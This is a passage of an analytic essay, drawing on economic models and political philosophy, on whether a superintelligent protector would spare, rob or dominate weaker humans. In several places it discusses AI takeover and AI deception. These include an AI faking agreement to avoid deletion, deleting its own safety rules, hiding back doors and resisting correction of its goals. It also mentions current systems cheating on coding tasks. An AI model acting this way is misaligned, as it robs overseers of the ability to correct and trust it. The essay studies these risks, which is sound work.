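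In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson applies this logic to machines. Thompson assumes that the superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare. It wants, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible, and needs zinc that humans own. It will buy the zinc or steal it, whichever gets it more in the end, and Thompson works out which it will choose as the humans' position gets worse.

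Humans can still punish a superintelligence for stealing their zinc, for instance by fining it or cutting off its electricity. They will do so if punishing it costs them less than the theft. If the theft harms them by 50 and they can recover the zinc and punish the thief for 30, they will, and the superintelligence can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. If punishment would cost them 80, they won't punish it, so it steals. Even when humans can punish theft, Thompson expects them to put up with some of it, as they put up with some ordinary crime.

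In the next scenario, the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, and humans can move some of their zinc production into a rival's territory. The superintelligence no longer buys anything, because taking is always cheaper. But if it takes everything, the humans leave for good. A patient superintelligence therefore "skims", taking little enough that they stay. The threat to leave is credible only if the rival would take less, perhaps because it has less use for zinc. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

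Then the humans lose their way out. They may be unable to move, the superintelligences may collude, or one of them may be far stronger than the rest. The humans now have no moves left in the game, and everything depends on how the superintelligence compares two plans. It can tax them every year, or it can take everything at once and live off what they produce afterwards, which won't be much, since they have learned that it isn't worth producing. Write

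- S for the one-time gain from taking everything,
- T for the yearly tax,
- s for the yearly yield after a full theft,
- δ for the discount factor, which is what a sack next year is worth compared with a sack today. It lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for a more patient agent.

Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, which adds up to T / (1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now and s in every later year, or S + δs / (1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

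T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

In Dov's valley, S might be the whole harvest of 100 sacks and T the tax of 40. If the farmers grow only 10 sacks a year after he has robbed them, his discount factor has to be at least 60 / 90, or about 0.67, for taxation to be worth as much to him as theft. With a discount factor of 0.8, Dov values taxation at 200 sacks and theft at 140, so he taxes. At 0.5 the values are 80 and 110, so he steals the harvest.

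In the last and bleakest case, the superintelligence gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many others have equally shaky claims on the same humans. It has no stake in later harvests, so if people build up a stock of zinc, it will take the lot. They can respond by producing only enough to live on. Robbing them is then hardly worth the trouble, and the superintelligence does better to ignore them. It may do better still to pay in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. The humans deliver, because otherwise it will take what little they have. If the zinc is worth E to the superintelligence, ignoring the humans is worth I, and β is the discount for waiting until delivery, it pays in advance when

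β ≥ I / E

With E at 20 and I at 12, β must be at least 0.6. Thompson took the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

The worst outcome thus occurs only if humans can't impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to go, and the superintelligence is too short-sighted to care about what they will produce later. Thompson says people fare worse with each step down, but that isn't quite true of the model's payoffs, since people who are paid in advance get the full benefit of a sale while taxed people get nothing back.

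A more serious weakness of the trick with credit is that it works only on a superintelligence that wants something people have yet to make. People can't withhold land, sunlight or metal in the ground, because these already exist.

A superintelligence could expect to live for a very long time and still prefer stealing now to collecting taxes later. Thompson expects it to be very patient, because software can be backed up and needn't die. But suppose it doesn't mind waiting and sees a 40% chance each year that a rival will displace it. A sack next year is then worth only 0.6 sacks now, which is below the 0.67 needed to keep it from stealing. If it could instead double whatever it seized every year by building more machines, it would value next year's sack at half a sack now, and would steal however long it expected to live. An agent in the middle of explosive growth may therefore have the least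 reason to wait for taxes.

Some safety researchers favour AI systems that don't look far ahead, because such systems have less reason to scheme for power. If such a system became overwhelmingly strong anyway, the model predicts that it would rob people at once.

A patient superintelligence might also own people. Thompson accepts this, and describes such an agent as a "rational slave-owner" that leaves humans with enough to stay productive. The model therefore gives much more reason to expect that people would survive than that they would be free.

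### From leaving people alone to keeping the peace

The humans in Thompson's model never rob each other. The model covers only the strong agent's restraint, meaning how much it takes for itself. Dov might take a moderate share of the grain and still do nothing to stop a burglary. To work out whether he would intervene, we have to add another step to the model, and that step is only an illustration.

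Suppose Dov rules a valley and takes 40% of its farmers' yearly harvest of 100 sacks as tax. If the farmers fight, they destroy 30 sacks' worth, so his tax falls from 40 sacks to 28 and the farmers lose the other 18. Keeping the peace is therefore worth 12 sacks a year to Dov, and he will do it only if it costs him less than that. If policing the valley costs 20 sacks a year, he won't do it, even though the valley as a whole would gain. The farmers could offer him ten sacks to make policing worthwhile and still be better off, but he could take the sacks and not police the valley.

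He also stops too early when he does police. Suppose each patrol costs him 3 sacks. The first would save 18 sacks a year, the second another 8, and the third another 4. His 40% share of those savings is 7.2, 3.2 and 1.6 sacks, so he pays for two patrols and tolerates the fights the third would have stopped. In Olson's terms, a ruler with a 40% share stops spending when another sack spent would add less than 2.5 sacks to the harvest.

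That is a poor basis for the near-perfect prevention that the worst dangers require. If one of the farmers could destroy the whole valley, Dov would spend a great deal to stop him, because his own income is at stake. He would tolerate a low but steady level of smaller-scale violence.

A selfish protector also protects output rather than people. An old widow who no longer farms pays no tax, so if Ben kills her, Dov loses nothing. A patient ruler has a reason to protect children, because they will pay tax one day. If Ben steals a sack from Ada, Dov can still tax it, so he minds only if the theft makes Ada plant less. If Ben enslaves Cai and makes him produce more than he did as a free man, Dov may be pleased. Olson remarked that hunter-gatherers have little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produces too little surplus to support the guards. That spares people who produce little from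 slavery, but it gives nobody a reason to protect them.

Real kings often protected widows too, because they couldn't easily tell who was productive and because an unpunished murder frightens taxpayers whoever the victim is. A superintelligence would know exactly what each person contributed and how far the news of a killing would spread, so it could be much more precise than any king in protecting only the people who contribute.

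### Do the weak stay useful?

So far, the farmers have always had something to offer. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, doubts in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that humans always will. An agent that helps others for a return has to expect the return to be worth more than the help. This may hold between humans and AIs of about equal ability, but AIs far more capable than any human would probably get little out of the relationship. Hendrycks points out that people often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. AIs may well come to exchange help among themselves and leave humans out.

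Thompson answers that a superintelligence might be better than any human at making zinc, yet still gain by leaving the zinc to humans, because computing power it uses on zinc is not available for designing nanomachines. Economists call this comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Her accountant, Betty, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

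The argument doesn't weaken as the gap in ability grows. If Alice earned a million dollars an hour, she would have even more reason to hire Betty. The argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks that humans become useless as soon as machines can do everything better.

But it compares trading with not trading, and a far stronger agent can also rob its trading partner. Alice never considers evicting Betty and using her office. Whether a superintelligence would do the equivalent depends on what it is short of. Unlike Alice, it isn't short of time, because it can copy itself. Salib and Goldstein think it would more likely be short of computer chips or energy. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI that needs chips could pay humans in food or medicine to look after its servers. But they need energy to survive, and an AI that needs energy and uses it more efficiently than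 humans do would want to take over the power supply and let them "starve in the dark".

The same limit appears in the condition for taxing rather than stealing. Suppose Dov acquires machines that can farm, so that driving everyone off the land now yields him 50 sacks a year instead of 10. With s at 50, the discount factor would have to be at least 60 / 50, or 1.2, for him to prefer taxing. That is impossible, so he takes the valley however patient he is. Greater patience would only make him give more weight to future years in which he gets 50 sacks instead of 40. A selfish protector keeps the weak around only as long as they bring in more than he could make from the space and materials they occupy.

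Salib and Goldstein reply that power may loosen such limits. For example, an AI short of energy might invent a working fusion reactor and then be short only of chips. That may be right, but humans need other things too, including land, water and a tolerable climate, and they lose their protection if any one of these becomes valuable enough to the superintelligence.

### Contracts that pay both sides

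Salib and Goldstein want the law to help realize whatever gains from trade exist. In their account, humans and advanced AIs start out in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies own their AIs and will switch off any that have the wrong goals, so an AI that expects this has a reason to act first. In their illustrative payoffs, an agent that attacks a passive opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if both hold back, each gets 3,000, so each side does better by attacking whatever the other does.

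Promising not to attack each other doesn't help, because the losing side would have no court left to enforce the promise. But courts can enforce small contracts, provided that the law lets AIs make contracts, own property and sue. For example, a seller who values some goods at 1 and a buyer who values them at 6 can agree on a price of 3, which leaves each of them with 3. They can trade again the next day, whereas an attack would end the trading. After 1,667 such trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

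The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that cooperation takes more rounds to win, but this is true only if the discounting is mild. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking is still better. The break-even rate is 0.06% per trade. If partners trade every day, that is roughly 20% a year, and a patient agent could easily stay below it. If they trade only once a year, the agent would have to discount by less than 0.06% a year, which is very demanding.

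Even when trade is worth more than attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If either the AI or humans expect the other side to strike, their best response is to strike first, which Hobbes called anticipation. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would also help with this problem, by signalling that humans mean to cooperate.

There is also some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to buy and sell Israeli and Palestinian shares became more inclined to vote for peace. But this evidence is about humans, who need many of the same things from each other and are much closer in power than a superintelligence and a person would be.

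Another of their examples shows how much the gap in power matters. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both would prefer a peace that gives them more than that, and many ways of dividing the resources would do so. If the AI instead has a 99% chance of winning a war that destroys only 1%, it can expect about 98% from fighting. It will reject any peace that gives it less, which leaves humans with at most about 2%.

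Salib and Goldstein concede that both incentives disappear for an arbitrarily powerful AI, because it would lose nothing by attacking and gain nothing by trading. They argue that only an extremely powerful AI would be in this position, one able to win so quickly and with so little loss that humans couldn't even wreck the resources it wanted. They think rights would make a difference for AIs of moderate power, which are too strong to control but still vulnerable. That case is reasonable to worry about, but a protector strong enough to police everyone reliably would probably be much more powerful than that.

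Trade might also end because the weak stop gaining from it. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an economy in which some agents are much more powerful than others. In equilibrium, the less capable agents don't adopt the products or services of the more powerful ones, and so get no economic benefit from them. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary life, where people buy things every day from companies far more capable than they are. Still, it would be rash to assume that gains from trade are permanent when economists' models give such different results.

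### Would property rights survive?

Sceptics argue that property rights would not protect humans from a superintelligence, because a property right is only an entry in a register that somebody with enough force is willing to uphold. They therefore find it absurd to expect, as some people do, that shares in AI companies will one day be worth whole galaxies. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. A superintelligence that wanted human property could also take it by force or, if it felt bound by the letter of the law, persuade people to sign it all away. Having many superintelligences might not help. They might respect one another's property to avoid the losses of a fight, but ignore human title deeds as humans ignore the territorial markings of dogs.

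Defenders reply that the first superintelligences may be developed from systems that companies have trained to obey the law and a written set of rules. If that training holds, and if governments and wealthy owners want to keep the present order through very fast change, money and property could survive more or less intact. The sceptics doubt that the training will hold, since today's systems already cheat on programming tasks. They add that an AI with good values might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived.

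The sceptics are surely right that a title deed can't restrain a superintelligence, but the strong often respect the property of people who couldn't defend it. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship typically can't vote, yet few governments tax them into ruin, because that would end the benefits of having them around. Weak agents can keep their rights if strong ones benefit from them. If the strong stop benefiting, as Dov does when he gets his farming machines, the rights last only if the strong agent values them for some other reason. In the defenders' scenario, that reason is a respect for law that people managed to give the machine, so property would survive even if human labour were worthless.

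### Would a more intelligent agent care more?

A superintelligence might work out for itself that it ought to protect the weak. People have become more knowledgeable over the centuries, and the philosopher Peter Singer has argued that they have also widened the circle of those they care about, from family and tribe to other nations and races. A much better reasoner might widen it further.

Hendrycks thinks this is possible but far too uncertain to rely on. It would guarantee human safety only if all of the following were true:

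1. There are moral truths, and reasoning can discover them.
2. Those truths are good for humans when an AI acts on them.
3. An AI that knows them will act on them, even when it wants something else.

Suppose there are moral truths and a superintelligence can find them. It might conclude that it should produce as much pleasure as possible, and that happier machines could produce more of it with the large amounts of space and energy that humans use. Or it might conclude, following Kant, that it must never treat a rational being merely as a means. It then wouldn't kill or lie to people, but it might not care much whether their lives went well. Or it might follow the philosopher John Rawls and ask what rules everyone would accept if nobody knew which place in society they would have. This would probably be good for humans if the AI counted them among "everyone", but Hendrycks observes that people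 who try this exercise rarely consider that they might turn out to be an animal, such as a cow.

The third premise seems the weakest. Intelligence helps an agent predict things and find ways to get what it wants. A superintelligence could know exactly how much Ada would suffer if Ben enslaved her and have no wish to prevent it, just as a good con man knows how his victims feel and cheats them anyway. Even humans, who evolved to depend on one another, aren't always moved to do what they know is right. Hendrycks puts more hope in deliberate measures, such as careful training, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions that include coalitions of AIs to restrain other AIs.

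If intelligence doesn't supply the concern, people have to build it in before the machine outgrows their control. Sekatskaya warns that they may spoil their chances by using force. An AI that people have threatened with deletion unless it adopts their values has a reason to fake agreement, and none to keep those values once the threat is gone. This seems right for an AI that already has other goals when the threats begin. It is less convincing if training shapes what the AI wants in the first place, because it would then have no earlier goals to defend. (Whether its values would stay the same afterwards is a separate problem.)

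Slight concern for weaker agents could be enough to make a far stronger one protect them when self-interest falls short. In the valley, policing is worth 12 sacks to Dov and would save the farmers another 18. If it takes 15 of his sacks, he ends up 3 short. Caring about each sack the farmers lose one-sixth as much as about a sack of his own would make up the difference, since a sixth of 18 is 3. A superintelligence with most of the solar system at its disposal might need only a tiny fraction of its resources to protect the people on Earth, so a very slight concern could be enough. Where self-interest gives no reason to protect someone, as with the widow, concern has to justify all the resources used, but the amount might still be small.

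The outcome then depends largely on what the stronger agent slightly cares about. An agent that mildly prefers humans to exist could be satisfied with a few thousand of them in a well-run park. One that cares about total happiness would stop Ben from beating the widow, but might also move her off her farm because a younger family would enjoy it more. She can expect to keep the farm only if the protector also thinks it is hers.

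## Can a protector be held to its promise when no one can punish it?

Suppose Dov has a reason to protect the farmers and offers them a deal. He will stop all theft in the valley in return for 40% of the harvest, and never more. If he keeps his word, they may well be glad of the bargain. But the strength that lets him stop all of them at once, and so makes him useful as a protector, also lets him break any promise about how he will use it. He could take 60% next year, for example.

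The farmers need a *credible commitment*, which is a promise that its maker will still have a reason to keep, or be unable to break, when the time comes. Dov may sincerely promise to protect them today and have a change of mind once the barns are full. Dov can punish Ada for breaking a promise to Ben, but nobody can punish Dov for breaking a promise to the farmers.

### Polecats, foxes and lions

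Hobbes accepted that subjects could not hold their protector to a promise. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, another chapter of *Leviathan*, the subjects promise one another to obey a sovereign who promises them nothing. Hobbes argued that the sovereign couldn't make a promise to the people as a whole, because until they have a ruler they are only a crowd, and nobody can accept it on their behalf. Separate promises to each subject would be void, because each has authorised everything the ruler does, including whatever they later complain about. And if some subjects accused him of breaking his terms while others denied it, no judge could settle the matter, so they would have to fight it out.

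The last argument is much the best of the three, since it doesn't depend on any theory of authorisation. If covenants are only words without a sword to enforce them, they can't bind the one who holds the sword. Hobbes didn't want to divide the sovereign's power either. He thought the English had fallen into civil war because so many of them believed that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared power.

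To readers who found this prospect miserable, Hobbes replied that the worst any government does to people in general is hardly noticeable beside the horrors of civil war. He added that rulers get no benefit from weakening their subjects, because a ruler's own strength lies in their vigour. (Olson's encompassing interest is a modern version of the same thought.)

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people set up governments so that they have a judge to appeal to when someone wrongs them. An absolute ruler can judge his subjects' quarrels with each other, but they have no one to appeal to when he wrongs them. Locke wrote that to agree to this, people would have to be so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He thought such subjects were still in the state of nature with respect to their ruler, and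 worse off than before, because they had given up the right to defend themselves and he had an army.

Locke granted that absolute rulers usually protect their subjects from one another, but he thought they did it for profit, much as Olson's rancher protects his cattle.

Whether Hobbes or Locke has the better case depends partly on the numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that raids cost the farmers 10 of their 100 sacks every year. Dov would end the raids for nothing, but each year there is a 1% chance that he turns on them and takes everything from then on. Over 20 years, the farmers can expect about 1,803 sacks with Dov and 1,800 without him. Over any longer period they do better without him. If the raids cost them half the harvest, as Hobbes might have guessed, Dov remains the better bet for more than 150 years. (These averages flatter him, because a farmer who loses everything starves.)

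Locke thought people should give the power to make laws to an assembly whose members have to live under those laws, and that they may remove rulers who betray their trust, by force if necessary. That is sensible advice for dealing with a king, who is one man and needs soldiers, but the farmers can't remove Dov. Hobbes's reassurance fails here too, because Dov's strength doesn't come from the farmers' vigour. Locke's criticism still applies to a protector who is far stronger than everyone else, even though his remedy doesn't work.

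### A fair bargain that fails tomorrow

Perhaps the farmers could make a deal before Dov becomes so strong. The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed why such deals can fail even when everyone is rational and well informed. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gave a general condition for this failure. The following example simplifies their models.

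The valley yields 100 sacks a year. A war would ruin a fifth of the land for good, and the winner would keep the rest. If Dov fought the farmers this year, he would have a 40% chance of winning. The cannon he is building will raise that to 90%.

If they fight this year, the farmers have a 60% chance of getting 80 sacks a year, an average of 48, and Dov has a 40% chance, an average of 32. Both sides do better if they agree to split the whole harvest 60 to 40, in line with their odds. The bargain looks fair, and Dov promises to keep it for ever.

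Next year he has his cannon. A war would now bring him 72 sacks a year on average, so he has no reason to settle for 40. The farmers can keep the peace only by giving him at least 72, which leaves them with 28 at most. They can see all this coming. Even if Dov let them have this year's entire harvest, four years of peace would bring them

100 + 28 + 28 + 28 = 184

sacks, whereas four years at 48 make 192. After that, fighting now gains them another 20 sacks for every year that passes. Unless the farmers are very impatient, they attack before Dov can finish the cannon, although both sides would have preferred to live under the 60–40 split.

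This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about anything or likes war. Fearon stressed that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. One of his examples is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns doubted that he would stop there, and the two countries fought a war that both governments had wanted to avoid.

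Powell's condition for two patient sides is that the declining one will fight if

(shift in the chance of winning) × (share that survives a war) > (share that a war destroys)

In the valley, the shift is 0.5 and four-fifths of the land survives, so the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2. If the cannon raised Dov's chances only from 40% to 60%, the left side would be 0.16, and the farmers would put up with it. Large and rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones. (A slow rise gives the declining side many good years before the bad ones arrive.)

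If a machine became overwhelmingly powerful within a few years, that would be a very large and rapid shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. Rebels face a similar choice when a peace treaty requires them to disarm, which is one reason civil wars are hard to end without an outside guarantor.

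Fearon mentioned that a rising side may avoid being attacked by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Dov could do this by giving the farmers a cannon. But then he could no longer stop all of them at once, which is what they wanted a protector to be able to do.

### What is left of the usual remedies

Rulers made believable promises long before anyone modeled the problem, but most of their methods depend on someone being able to hurt the ruler.

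**Reputation.** A king who repays his loans can borrow again, so he has a reason to repay. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, accepted that this matters but thought it seldom suffices. A king in danger of losing a war needs money immediately and cares little about his credit in ten years. He may also find another lender. Edward I of England seized the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. A ruler therefore has reason to keep a good name only among people whose help he still needs. If Dov needs nothing from anyone in the valley, he loses nothing when they think badly of him, although he might still care what an equally strong neighbour thinks.

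People who deal with each other every day can punish a cheat by cheating him back the next day. This fails in Fearon's example of two gunslingers, who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would like best of all to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future meetings doesn't deter either of them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. The farmers can retaliate against Dov by growing less, as the humans do in Thompson's model, but only if they survive the first betrayal and he still wants their grain.

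**Hostages and bonds.** Medieval rulers sometimes handed over a son as security for a treaty, and a builder may deposit money that he forfeits if he doesn't finish the job. A bond only has to be worth more to the protector than he would gain by breaking his promise. In the earlier example of an impatient Dov, robbing the farmers was worth 110 sacks to him and taxing them was worth 80, so a bond slightly above 30 sacks would keep him honest. But Dov is strong enough to take the bond back, so it works only if the farmers can destroy it faster than he can recover it. He could let them wire his granary with explosives, for example, and this would work if he never found a way to cut the wires. He would also have to trust them not to blow it up when he had done nothing wrong, so the best security is something that he treasures and the farmers have no use for.

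**Self-imposed limits.** Dov himself would gain from a limit on his taxes. He collects 40 sacks if the farmers expect the usual 40% rate, but only 30 if they expect 60%, because they then grow half as much. So before they plant, he wants them to believe in the 40% limit. After the harvest, with 100 sacks in the barns, he can take 60 of them. North and Weingast made the same observation about states: security for the subjects can raise the ruler's revenue, but that isn't sufficient to keep the ruler consistent. A limit that Dov has set himself, and can lift whenever he likes, restrains him only while he wants it to. (Hobbes noticed this too. Someone who can bind himself, he wrote elsewhere in *Leviathan*, can also release himself.)

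One way to hold a protector to its promise is to give someone else the power to veto its decisions, and England after 1688 is the standard example of this working. The Stuart kings had been unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. At the end of the year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal, and the Crown repaid nobody until 1628. After Parliament deposed James II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the new king needed its consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the sort of people who lent him money. He could no longer dismiss judges at will. From 1694 the Bank of England handled the government's loans, and it would have had to stop payments at once if the government had stopped paying interest.

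Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. Borrowing so much more would normally raise the interest rate, so lenders must have come to think that the government was much more likely to repay. North and Weingast conceded that economic conditions also played an important part, but doubted that these conditions could explain how suddenly the borrowing grew. The king also benefited, because he could now afford a major war against France.

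Parliament's votes and vetoes constrained the Crown because Parliament had already removed two kings, and everybody knew it could remove a third. North and Weingast remarked that if England had had a standing army, the Crown would have controlled it, and the country's history would very likely have been different. In *Accessing the State*, the political scientist Anne Meng argues similarly that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens his potential challengers. The farmers have no comparable power over Dov. If he let them elect a council with a veto over his taxes, the veto would bind him only for as long as he chose to respect it.

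*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) presents a mathematical model of a leader who needs captains to fight off challengers and has to promise them a share of the revenue. If he deals with each captain in private, he can cheat them one at a time, and because they know this, he can't recruit many. If he gathers them in a court, they all hear about it when he cheats one, and if they then all desert him, he falls to the next challenger. That threat makes his promises believable, so he can recruit more captains and becomes more powerful.

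To see how much this depends on the challengers, suppose that Dov collects 40 sacks a year and pays his captains 10 of them. A challenger turns up every ten years on average. With loyal captains, Dov beats nine challengers out of ten, so he can expect to rule for 100 years and keep 3,000 sacks. If he stops paying, he keeps all 40 sacks a year but loses to the first challenger, so he can expect about 400 sacks. He therefore does better by paying. But if no challenger will ever come, paying the captains costs him 10 sacks a year and brings him nothing, and the captains can't do anything if he stops. A superintelligence with machines for soldiers would be in this second position from the start.

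### Promises in source code

All these remedies give the protector a reason to keep its word. A promise can also be credible because the protector is unable to break it, and artificial agents may be better placed than kings to make such promises. Other agents can sometimes read the instructions a computer program follows, whereas nobody could inspect James I's mind to see whether he intended to repay.

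The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) what reading them could achieve. Imagine two players who face Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma only once. Ordinarily both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 by holding back. But now each player submits a program that makes the choice for it, and each program can read the text of the other before choosing. Consider this one:

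*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, attack.*

If both players submit this program, the two texts match, both programs hold back, and each player gets 3,000. If one player submits a different program, the texts don't match, so the other program attacks and the player who switched gets at most 1,000. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form an equilibrium without a court or a second round.

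Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are brittle, since one extra comma would stop them from cooperating. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász and colleagues described sturdier programs, which cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways.

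A superintelligence could not make a deal of this kind with humans simply by being transparent, because the program above still relies on punishment. It keeps the other player honest by attacking, and an attack by the farmers doesn't bother Dov. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it can secure whatever the other one does. A very strong player can secure nearly everything. The AI in the last section, which could expect 98% of all resources from a war, would accept no deal that left humans with more than 2%, even if all the programs were easy to read.

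If the weak can read a machine's code, they can decide whether to let it become strong. They can agree if they see that its instructions contain no way for it to enslave them, and refuse if they see anything else. They have to check before they give up their power, because they can't refuse afterward.

### An enforcer built by equals

Before Dov, when Ada, Ben and Cai were about equally strong, they could have built a protector together instead of waiting for someone to come down from the hill. They would agree on its rules, each check every part of it, and switch it on only when all three were satisfied. They would hand over their weapons only after that.

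Bostrom discussed arrangements like this in *Superintelligence* (2014). If several powers emerge from the transition to advanced AI and none is dominant, they might unite by treaty and could jointly build a machine to enforce it. Like Hobbes's sovereign, the machine would make no promises, but its builders wouldn't need any because they could write the treaty's terms into it.

Building the machine together also helps with the problem of shifting power. If Ada and Ben hand their power to a machine that favours neither of them, Ben doesn't have to fear that Ada will be stronger later. They could transfer it in small steps, one weapon each at a time, so that nobody gets far enough ahead to profit from a sudden attack.

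The conditions are demanding, though. The parties have to be roughly equal in strength when they negotiate. If Ada is already ten times as strong as the others, she can insist on a machine that leaves her the best fields, and they will probably have to agree. They also need time, which they may not have if each is racing to build a private protector first. An agent in a race has good reasons not to slow down and show everyone its designs. And the machine protects only those its builders thought to include. Cai's labourers have nothing to bargain with because they own no weapons to hand over.

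If Ben hides a back door in the machine, everyone else will have disarmed to his benefit. A back door seems less likely when three suspicious builders check each other's work than when one builds alone, but a single successful one would give its builder a permanent advantage.

### Can the weak check what they are shown?

All of this assumes that people can tell what a program will do by inspecting it, which in general they can't. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem showing that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. Inspection is also little help with a modern AI system, which consists mostly of billions of numbers produced by training and not written by any human, so Ada could have a complete copy and still not know whether it would rob her.

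Rice's theorem rules out a checking method that works for all programs, but the farmers need to check only one, and they can refuse to switch on anything that wasn't designed to be checkable. It may take a superintelligence to find a proof that a program will never do a certain thing, but a short and simple program can check the proof once it exists. The farmers therefore don't have to be as clever as Dov to catch a mistake in his proof, which is one of the few advantages the weak have. They do have to understand what he has proved. A proof that the machine will never take grain without permission is reassuring only if they know how permission is defined in the proof.

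They also have to know that the program they read is the one that is running. Dov could show them one program and run another in the cellar. Farmers who built the hardware themselves can be fairly confident of this at first, but much less so after the machine has made its own replacement parts for ten years.

A protector that can rewrite itself can also delete the rules in its code. If its goal is to make as much zinc as possible, and a separate rule forbids it to rob people, it has a reason to delete that rule, or to leave its own code alone and build a second machine without the rule. A ban on rewriting would have to cover successors, copies, hired helpers and advice to strangers, and an agent much cleverer than the people who wrote the ban may well find something they left out. If keeping its promise is itself one of the machine's main goals, it has no such reason to get around the rule,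 and it would refuse a rewrite that it expected to make it break the promise. Its goals could still change without its intending it.

A very strong agent's promise is probably most dependable when the agent wants to keep it and others checked it before the agent became strong. This is close to saying that the farmers should choose a trustworthy protector, which falls short of the guarantee they asked for.

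### Living at another's mercy

Suppose Dov keeps every promise for fifty years, and nobody in the valley suffers a single theft. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still object. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices arbitrarily, that is, without having to take account of their interests and opinions. He called this domination. It doesn't require any actual interference, so even a slave whose kind master never whips him is unfree.

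Pettit pointed out that someone who lives at another's mercy learns to watch his moods, flatter him, and keep quiet about anything that might annoy him. Even if Dov never takes a sack from Ada, she might spend her life making sure he likes her.

One reply is that freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether someone could interfere. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have defended views like this. If Ada's neighbours robbed her every other winter before Dov came, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that Dov will ever rob her, then on their view she is much freer than she was. Pettit could answer that the chance is small only because Dov happens to be kind, just as a slave may be left alone only because his master is kind.

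That answer is weaker against a machine that the farmers built together. If nobody can flatter or annoy it, Ada has no reason to watch its moods. And if she helped write its rules, and it lets the farmers change them by a fair procedure, its interference isn't arbitrary in Pettit's sense. It has to take account of what they think, as a calculator has to follow arithmetic. Much depends on whether it really is unable to do otherwise. If it could drop the procedure at will, the farmers would be in the same position as they were with Dov.

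Thomas Simpson raised a different difficulty in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Any group of people large enough to restrain a tyrant is also large enough to tyrannise over one of its own members, and nobody else can stop it. Before Dov arrived, Ben and Cai could have driven Ada off her land any day they agreed to. She was already at their mercy, so Pettit can't fairly compare her life under Dov with a life in which nobody has power over her. Still, Ben and Cai would have had to agree first, and Ada could have tried to persuade one of them to refuse, whereas Dov can act without anyone's agreement.

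## Will a protector keep its purpose as its goals change?

Even if Dov has no wish to break his promise, the farmers can lose their protection, because he may change without noticing. He might begin by stopping thefts. After a few years he sees that most thefts follow a night of drinking, so he closes the tavern. Then he works out that the remaining thefts follow quarrels and quarrels follow gossip, so he forbids the farmers to visit each other after dark. At every step he thinks he is doing the job he took on, but after forty years his rules confine the farmers like prisoners.

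This is *goal drift*, a change over time in what an agent or institution pursues, without anyone having chosen it for good reasons. It calls for different safeguards from a deliberate breach of promise. A bond deters Dov only if he knows he is about to break his word. If Ada asks him whether he still means to protect her, he will say yes and mean it, so even a perfect lie detector would not reveal the drift. But because he has nothing to hide, he may welcome an inspection, and he may even reopen the tavern when Ada shows him what they originally agreed.

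### Why an agent would guard its goals

Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro both argued that almost any agent has a reason to keep its current goals. Suppose someone offers Dov a potion that would make him stop caring about theft and care only about roses. He would be content after drinking it, but he has to decide beforehand, while he still wants fewer thefts. Drinking it would lead to more thefts, so he refuses. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence that makes paperclips and considers preserving ecosystems instead. It would decide by asking which choice leads to more paperclips.

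If the argument holds, a superintelligent protector would use its intelligence to keep its goals from changing, for instance by testing every upgrade before installing it. This would help the farmers if its goals are good, but the protector would have the same reason to resist anyone who tried to correct goals that were slightly wrong.

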